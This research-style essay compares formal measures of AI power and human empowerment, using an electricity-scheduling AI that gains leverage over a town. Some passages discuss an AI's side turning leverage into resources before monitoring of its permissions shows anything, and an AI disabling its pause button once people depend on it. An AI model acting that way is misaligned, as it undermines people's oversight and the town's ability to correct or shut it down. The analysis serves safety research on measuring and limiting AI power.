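Salge and colleagues say empowerment can describe very different situations in the same way. They repeat three examples from the inventors of empowerment: money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees, and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. Status is close to what Emerson meant by power, since it depends on how others respond. If empowerment covers status, perhaps it should cover leverage too.

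The demand calculation partly supports the claim. A chimpanzee that can make others give up their food can bring about outcomes that a low-ranking one can't, and the formula counts those outcomes if the model includes how the others respond. But it counts the number of different concessions an agent can get, whatever their size. Suppose one AI could get a town to change any one of ten street-lamp timetables, each a concession of size 1. It would have 14 outcomes and 3.81 bits of empowerment, with leverage of 1. Another AI that could get a single concession of size 100 would have 5 outcomes and 2.32 bits. The formula applies to both cases, but it ranks the first AI higher even though the town would give up more to the second.

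### Multi-agent POWER

The original definition of POWER treats other people as part of the environment. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project supervised by Turner, extended it to games with several players. In these games, each player has a goal drawn at random, called a type, and all players choose their actions at the same time. A player's POWER is the best reward that player could expect, averaged over types, if everyone else kept to their present strategies:

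POWER of player i = E[max over a of uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here a is one of player i's actions, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and uᵢ is the expected reward.

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of the players' POWER is at least that total. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In chess, for example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the rewards add up to 0. But two beginners each have POWER of 1, because each could win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves. As they improve, each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable.

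The theorem doesn't cover the town's dealings with the AI, because the two sides' combined payoff isn't constant. In the last stage, it is 100 if they reach an agreement and zero after a refusal. The definition still applies, but the answer it gives depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about the town.

If the modeller works out the town's replies while the rival is in business and then holds them fixed, the town refuses anything above 10 at every stage, and the AI's POWER stays at 0.83. If the modeller recalculates the replies after each loss, POWER rises from 0.83 to 0.93, as in the first table. In a comment on Stavrianos's post, Turner says he considered and rejected a third option, defining power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts. Under that definition, the town would refuse every demand, and the AI's POWER would be 0.80 throughout.

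Recalculating the replies can give more than one answer. If the town knew that refusing a demand would change nothing, it would have no reason to accept one, so suppose now that a refusal ends the service. The number of outcomes stays the same, because "service withheld" is already one of them. In the last stage, the town would give up as much as 100 if it had to. But if the AI expects the town to refuse anything above 10, it has no reason to ask for more, and the town loses nothing by being ready to refuse. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every other limit between 0 and 100. The AI's POWER can therefore range from 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the equilibrium.

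The first table also depends on the council deciding only after it hears a demand and being unable to bind itself beforehand. If the council could pass a law against giving up more than 10, and the AI's controller believed that the law would hold, the AI would have only five outcomes even in the last stage. The council would have improved its position by giving up some of its own options. In the comments on Stavrianos's post, Turner mentions a similar tactic, in which a driver in a game of chicken tears off the steering wheel, but he leaves such tactics outside the project's scope. Another commenter objects that the definition creates the new problem of inferring what strategies the others will use. For the town, measuring leverage consists mostly of making that inference.

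### Experiments with a human who doesn't adapt

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI tested a different multi-agent version of POWER in small simulated mazes. A simulated human first learns how to pursue many possible goals while the AI moves at random. The human's behaviour then stays fixed while the AI learns the best way to pursue its own goals in response. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour seems fixed by comparison.

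In one maze of 31 cells, the human and the AI had unrelated goals. The human generally had less POWER in positions where the AI had more, although neither could touch or block the other. Harris then forbade the two agents to occupy the same cell. When both were short-sighted, they came to prefer positions away from each other, which brought their interests somewhat closer together. But a far-sighted AI had the most POWER in positions where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the AI's planning horizon grew.

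An option-based measure can therefore detect power over another agent. It probably does so here because the AI's rewards depend on where both agents are, so trapping the human gives the AI more control over which rewards it gets. The four-state electricity model had nothing similar, because none of its outcomes described what the town had to give up.

But the human in the maze doesn't learn to stay out of the corridor, so the experiment shows only what an AI can do to someone whose behaviour is fixed, not how demands become more effective as people lose their alternatives. A town modelled this way would still give the replies it learned while the rival was in business. Harris also reports that the AI's initial behaviour affected the results fairly strongly in early tests. A human who had learned alongside a predictable AI was usually easier to exploit than one who had learned alongside a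 random AI.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) assume that people can respond to the AI's past actions, because those actions affect the present state of the world. They don't model human behaviour as a best response to the AI's policy, since people can't observe a policy.

In the town example, this approach would let the AI's options grow as the council gains experience. Suppose the council still refuses everything above 10 when the rival leaves, but raises its limit by 10 after each period in which the AI withholds its service, until the limit reaches 40. The AI then has 5 outcomes at first, 6 after one interruption, 7 after two and 8 after three. This seems closer to how councils behave than either a fixed reply or an instant adjustment. Unlike those two models, it also gives the AI's controller a reason to interrupt the service.

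### Multi-agent empowerment

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends empowerment to several agents using the theory of interfering radio channels. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future sensor, and the other agents' actions as noise. The method repeatedly adjusts each agent's signal to the noise from the others until no agent can gain by changing only its own signal, which is again a Nash equilibrium.

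In one experiment, two agents each turn their own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. Each agent tries to maximise its own empowerment. When one is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When they are about equally strong, both can reach the upright position, but each generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. If one agent instead maximises the other's empowerment, it can help a weak partner swing upright that could not do so alone.

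The rival's exit in the earlier noisy meter example is like removing such interference. A demand works differently because the town's action depends on what the AI has asked for, while the interference model treats other agents' actions as noise unrelated to the AI's signal. The paper leaves measuring influence over others with empowerment to future work.

It also mentions a 2019 method by Jaques and colleagues that rewards an agent for its causal effect on what other agents do. If this effect is used to measure leverage, the result depends on how the modeller describes the other agent's actions. Suppose the AI always makes one of the ten demands, and the modeller records only whether the town accepts or refuses. The most information a demand can carry to that reply is 1 bit in each of the first three stages. In the last stage it is 0, because the town accepts every demand on the list, so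 the measure would show the AI having no influence over the town's answer even though the town could not refuse any of the demands.

### Turning leverage into resources

In the cases so far, the AI's extra options last only while the town keeps giving in, but concessions can also pay for things that the AI keeps. Suppose a new generator costs 120 and gives the AI one more plan to run. If the AI's controller collects the full leverage for 12 periods and spends it all on generators for the AI, it can buy 1, 4, 7 or 10, depending on the stage. The AI then has 5, 8, 11 or 14 outcomes, as in the first table, even if it never makes another demand.

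Leverage can therefore rise before any lasting increase in the option set. When the rival leaves, the town is immediately willing to give up 40 per period, but the first generator arrives three periods later. Someone monitoring the AI's equipment and permissions would see nothing unusual until then. The controller could also demand permissions directly, such as control of the town's water pumps. If the controller kept the generators for another business, the company's option set would change but the AI's would not.

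A far-sighted measure could count the generators before the controller buys them, provided the model includes money and purchases. But it might not distinguish well between high and low leverage. At leverage of 10, the first generator is 12 periods away instead of three, which hardly matters with a discount factor close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, a lasting reward loses 27% of its value if it starts three periods later and 72% if it starts 12 periods later.

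Resources can in turn increase leverage. In an earlier example, the AI drove out its rival by buying up the weather data the rival needed. If the data cost 200, a controller that collected 10 per period could afford it after 20 periods. The rival would then leave, and the town would be willing to give up 40.

### How the town can restore the balance

Emerson expected unequal relations to be unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and the weaker party then tries to make the relation less painful or less unequal.

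The first response, which Emerson calls cost reduction, is a change in values that makes the demands easier to bear. Residents who once objected strongly to sharing their meter readings might come to object less, so that the burden of the concession falls from 25 to 10. This doesn't reduce the AI's leverage. If leverage is 40, the town would previously have accepted one such demand, and now it would accept four. Emerson makes the same point about a person who adjusts to one painful demand but remains vulnerable to new ones.

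Four other responses, called *balancing operations*, change the relation itself. There are four because Emerson's definition of dependence has two factors, and each can change for either party. The table shows the effect of each operation applied separately to the last stage, when the town has no alternative. The AI's share is the portion of the service's value to the town that the AI receives under an equal Nash split. The last column counts outcomes in the model with ten demands.

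| Operation | What changes | Leverage | AI's share | AI's outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 50 | 14 |
| Withdrawal | The service is worth only 70 to the town | 70 | 35 | 11 |
| New alternatives | A neighbouring town's dispatchers offer a service worth 50 | 50 | 25 | 9 |
| Giving status | The AI's owner would lose 20 in prestige by leaving | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| Coalition | Several towns together can cost the owner 40 per town | 100 | 30 | 14 |

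Withdrawal means wanting the service less. The town might give up flexible electricity prices and run its factories on a fixed timetable. The AI's leverage would fall by 30, but the town would keep 35 instead of 50, so by its old standards it would be worse off. In Emerson's example, a child who has to put up with a dominant playmate loses interest in playing. Emerson expects withdrawal mainly when the other three responses are blocked.

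The second operation is to find new alternatives. Emerson says that a community of borrowers with only one lender is ready to welcome another, and that the weaker parties may also form ties with each other. Two towns that use the same AI could agree that their dispatchers will help each other in an emergency. This reduces the AI's leverage without either town giving up anything it wants, but it works only if the dispatchers have stayed in practice.

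Giving the stronger party status makes it value the relationship more. The town could name the AI's owner as its official energy partner and show its control room to visiting mayors. Emerson notes that prestige is often easy to give and highly valued by those who receive it. The AI's leverage stays at 100, but its owner now has something to lose too. If the AI makes its own demands, this works only if the AI wants something the town can give.

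A coalition of weaker parties deprives the stronger party of alternatives. Suppose the AI's owner gets cheap electricity for its data centre from one town and could easily get it from another. A single town can't use the electricity supply as a threat, but all the towns together can. Emerson distinguishes forming a coalition, which increases the weaker parties' power, from finding alternatives to the stronger party, which reduces the stronger party's power.

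If the town accepts every demand up to the AI's leverage, withdrawal and new alternatives reduce the AI's outcomes, and therefore its empowerment and POWER. Giving status and forming a coalition don't affect either measure, although the coalition leaves the AI with a smaller share than withdrawal does. Both changes make the AI's side less willing to end the service, which a count of the demands the town would accept doesn't include.

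Coalitions can also limit what a powerful party may demand. Emerson gives the example of a dean who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the same faculty would side with the professor. Emerson uses the word "authority" for power that a group supports and limits in this way. The towns could similarly agree that the AI may decide when factories draw power but may not ask for residents' data. If they all enforced the agreement, it would also be more believable that any one of them would refuse.

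Restoring the balance takes time, and the AI's side can use that time to buy resources. Suppose that on the day the rival leaves, the town asks it to return, and the rival takes six periods to do so. By then the AI's controller could have collected 240, enough to buy two generators. Leverage falls back to 10 when the rival returns, but the AI keeps the generators. It can now reach six outcomes instead of four without making any demands, with 2.58 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.86.

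## Checking whether measures of human power show the change

The option-based measures describe the AI, but the town's position has got worse, so perhaps an analyst should measure the town's power instead.

### Counting the town's choices

At the start, the town can use the AI, the rival, its dispatchers or the backup centre, or it can go without a scheduler. If each of these five choices leads to a different outcome, the town's empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It falls to 2 bits when the rival leaves, to 1.58 when the dispatchers lose their skill and to 1 when the backup centre closes. The AI's empowerment stays at 2 bits throughout, so the town's empowerment is a better measure of the change.

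But the figure depends only on how many alternatives the town has lost, not on what they were worth. Closing the backup centre while the rival was still in business would also lower the town's figure from 2.32 bits to 2, although leverage would stay at 10. Dispatchers who are worth 13 after 30 periods without practice still count as a full option, so someone has to decide when to stop counting them. Outcomes that nobody cares about also count, like the colours of the control-room lamp in the AI's case.

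Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an environment in which such outcomes outweigh the useful ones. A person wants to enter one of four rooms and can also flip seven switches that don't matter to any of the person's goals. The AI can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. Over three steps, the person has 3.70 bits of empowerment with working doors and 9 bits with working switches. An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore make the switches work and keep every room shut.

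### Measuring whether the town can reach its goals

Heitzig and Potham replace the count with chances of success. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would attain it if they pursued it, given how they would behave and how the AI will behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write the person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, so the AI doesn't need to know which one the person has. The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. I leave out the full version's discount for goals that take longer to reach.

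Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent of 2. With that exponent, a person who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit, while a person with an even chance of attaining each of four goals has 0 bits, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. The exponent also makes the scale symmetrical around 0. With four goals, complete control gives 2 bits and pure chance, where each goal comes about a quarter of the time whatever the person does, gives −2 bits.

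Suppose the town has enough spare power each evening for one of four things: running the foundry, charging the buses, filling the reservoir or lighting the stadium. While the AI cooperates, the town succeeds at whichever it chooses. Every C(g) is 1, so the sum is 4 and the town has 2 bits. These values are the same at every stage, because the town doesn't use its alternatives.

If the AI withholds and the town knows it, the town turns to its best alternative. Suppose the rival succeeds with probability 0.9, the dispatchers with 0.6 and the backup centre with 0.3. With the rival available, the town has log₂(4 × 0.9²) = 1.70 bits of power. The table gives the town's power in bits under four assumptions about the AI, if the town can always switch in time.

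| Leverage | AI always cooperates | AI withholds in 1% of periods | AI withholds in half of periods | AI always withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.70 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.36 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.76 | −1.47 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.00 | −∞ |

The same measure can therefore show none of the town's dependence or a great deal of it, depending on what the analyst assumes the AI will do. In the last column, the measure also reflects what each alternative was worth. Closing the backup centre while the rival was in business would leave the town's power at 1.70 bits and leverage at 10. Power and leverage don't change in proportion, though. Leverage rises by 30 with each loss, while the town's power falls by 1.17 bits, then by 2 bits, then without limit, because the formula depends on ratios and each halving of the chance of success lowers power by 2 bits.

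The minus infinity appears because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow situations in which a person can attain no goal. Heitzig and Potham rule this out by requiring every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps power at 0 or above. If we add a fifth goal that the town's present situation already satisfies, the last column becomes 2.08, 1.29, 0.44 and 0.

### What to assume about the AI

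Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for the AI itself, so they calculate people's power from what the AI plans to do. If the AI plans to help, it would put the town at 2 bits throughout, and its calculation would show no problem with the town's dependence on it. To remedy this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or turn against people. As the table shows, a 1% chance of withholding for a single period makes almost no difference. A permanent breakdown matters much more, because at a risk of 1% per period, the AI has a 63% chance of having failed by period 100. Once it has failed, the last column applies.

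*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, treats people as more cautious. It assumes they plan for the worst action the AI hasn't publicly ruled out, but still calculates their power from what the AI actually does. Unless the AI had committed itself to serving the town, a town of such people would use the rival, then the dispatchers, then the backup centre. Its power would be 1.70, 0.53 and −1.47 bits, even though the AI would have cooperated. In the last stage, the town has nothing to lose by trying the AI, and if it does, its power jumps back to 2 bits just as the AI's leverage reaches 100.

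Heitzig and Potham don't claim that people are this cautious. They chose the assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments. It does so here, because a binding promise to serve would put the town at 2 bits in every stage. If the town could enforce that promise, the AI's leverage would disappear too.

An AI with this objective may also resist being switched off by people who depend on it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused. The AI leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. If pausing reduced the person's power by more, the AI would tolerate it less often. The electricity AI would therefore have most reason to disable its pause button once the town had lost its alternatives.

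### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment with empowerment through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. It measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching events. They prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information is how much information a person's actual behaviour transmits from actions to events, while empowerment is the most that any behaviour could transmit. If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can usually guess their goal from the result. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, converts a limit on wrong guesses into a minimum number of bits, which is the floor. For the town, the floor is 2 bits at every stage if the AI cooperates, and 1.00, 0.04, 0 and 0 bits at successive stages if it withholds.

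High attainment therefore guarantees some revelation and some empowerment, but neither guarantees attainment. The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment with no revelation and no chance of success. Revelation can be high even when people never get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with 0.9 bits of revelation, where the person attains each of two goals 90% of the time. If someone rewires it so that pursuing either goal produces the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. Similarly, the council's wishes would be just as easy to infer if an AI charged the buses whenever the council asked for the foundry, and vice versa.

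These are constructed cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was rewired, which should have helped the measures agree. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. But empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in only 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the attainment floor did so in only 41.8%.

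Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a version of the floor that an analyst can calculate from a deployed system's records to monitor how much power its users keep. It requires only how often people attained the goal they were pursuing and how many of the possible goals came about on average, intended or not. The town's records would show success every evening and exactly one of the four goals attained, which gives 2 bits at every stage. More data wouldn't help, because every record comes from an evening when the AI cooperated.

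Planned evenings without the AI would supply what is missing, if the analyst kept those records separate. If a failed evening achieves none of the four goals, the floor for those evenings would be 1.50 bits with the rival available, 0.77 with the dispatchers, 0.32 with the backup centre and 0 with none of these.

### Bystander disempowerment

An AI can also reduce the power of people it doesn't serve. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated grids of 25 squares. Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that worked only for the user. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square and then received a new goal, with walls and boxes in their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted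 the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

The table shows how often this happened in 100 randomly generated layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
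| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always leave the bystander worse off. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistants' training already allowed for a bystander moving at random, so they had less reason to intervene.

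In some layouts the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In others the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. An assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as trapped, so the measure would show no disempowerment if it used that assistant as the baseline.

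The researchers also trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

When applied to the town, this kind of comparison makes the AI appear to empower the town more with every alternative the town loses. The reference is an AI that always withholds its service. The comparison uses the maximum version of empowerment, because a town that always chose the AI would otherwise score 0 throughout. Without the AI's service, the town has one fewer outcome at each stage, so its empowerment is 2, 1.58, 1 and 0 bits instead of 2.32, 2, 1.58 and 1. The AI therefore adds 0.32 bits at the start, 0.42 after the rival leaves, 0.58 after the dispatchers lose their skill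 and 1 bit at the end.

The comparison can also miss a loss that the AI caused. Suppose the rival has left and the dispatchers have lost their skill because the AI did their work. The town can use the AI, use the backup centre or go without. With the reference AI, it could use its dispatchers, use the backup centre or go without, which is also three outcomes. The difference is 0, even though leverage has risen from 40 to 70.

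The measure works better for a bystander in the original sense. Suppose a large city switches from the rival to the AI because the AI is better, and the rival closes for lack of business, leaving a small town nearby with 2 bits. If the AI had scheduled at random, the city would have stayed with the rival, and the town would still have 2.32 bits.

### Power regularisation

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another as the reward the other would lose if the first took its most harmful action for one step and then returned to its expected policy, while everyone else kept to theirs. *Power regularisation* means training agents to maximise their task reward minus λ times the power others have over them, where λ sets how much reward they will give up for safety.

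For example, workers on an assembly line may produce more than workers who each make a whole product, but any one of them can stop the line. Li and Dennis tested this trade-off in a simulated kitchen, where two cooks could share a nearby pot or use private pots further away. Under the best plan, the cooks made nine soups, with one using the shared pot, but the other could ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. They made eight using only private pots. With λ at 0.25, one of the two training methods reduced the average reward from 104.9 to 94.4, while the cooks' power over each other fell from more than 200 to less than 90. In another version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The same method again reduced the reward by about a tenth, and the cooks' power over each other fell from six figures to less than 140.

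The electricity AI's expected policy is to serve the town, and the most harmful thing it can do in one period is withhold electricity. If the town can switch within the same period to its best alternative, worth a, the town loses 100 − a. The AI's power over the town is then 10, 40, 70 and 100 in the four stages, equal to its leverage in each.

But Li and Dennis's agents act at the same time. If the town learns only at the end of the period that the AI has withheld its work, the AI is working again before the town can use its alternatives. The town therefore loses 100 whatever those alternatives are worth, and the AI's power is 100 at every stage. The stages would differ again if the departure were longer. If the AI withheld its work for ten periods and the town switched after the first, the town would lose an average of 19, 46, 73 or 100 per period, depending on the stage. Li and Dennis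 leave departures of more than one step to future work.

If the town can switch at once, power regularisation gives it a reason to pay for alternatives. Once the rival has left, keeping the dispatchers in practice costs 4 per period and holds the AI's power at 40 instead of 70. The town would pay for this if λ exceeded 4/30, or about 0.13.

The measure also falls when the AI's side uses its leverage. If the town already concedes 60 per period in the last stage, it keeps 40, so it would lose only 40 if the AI withheld. The AI's power over the town would appear to drop from 100 to 40, even though the town is worse off. An analyst would have to add the 60 back to get the AI's leverage.
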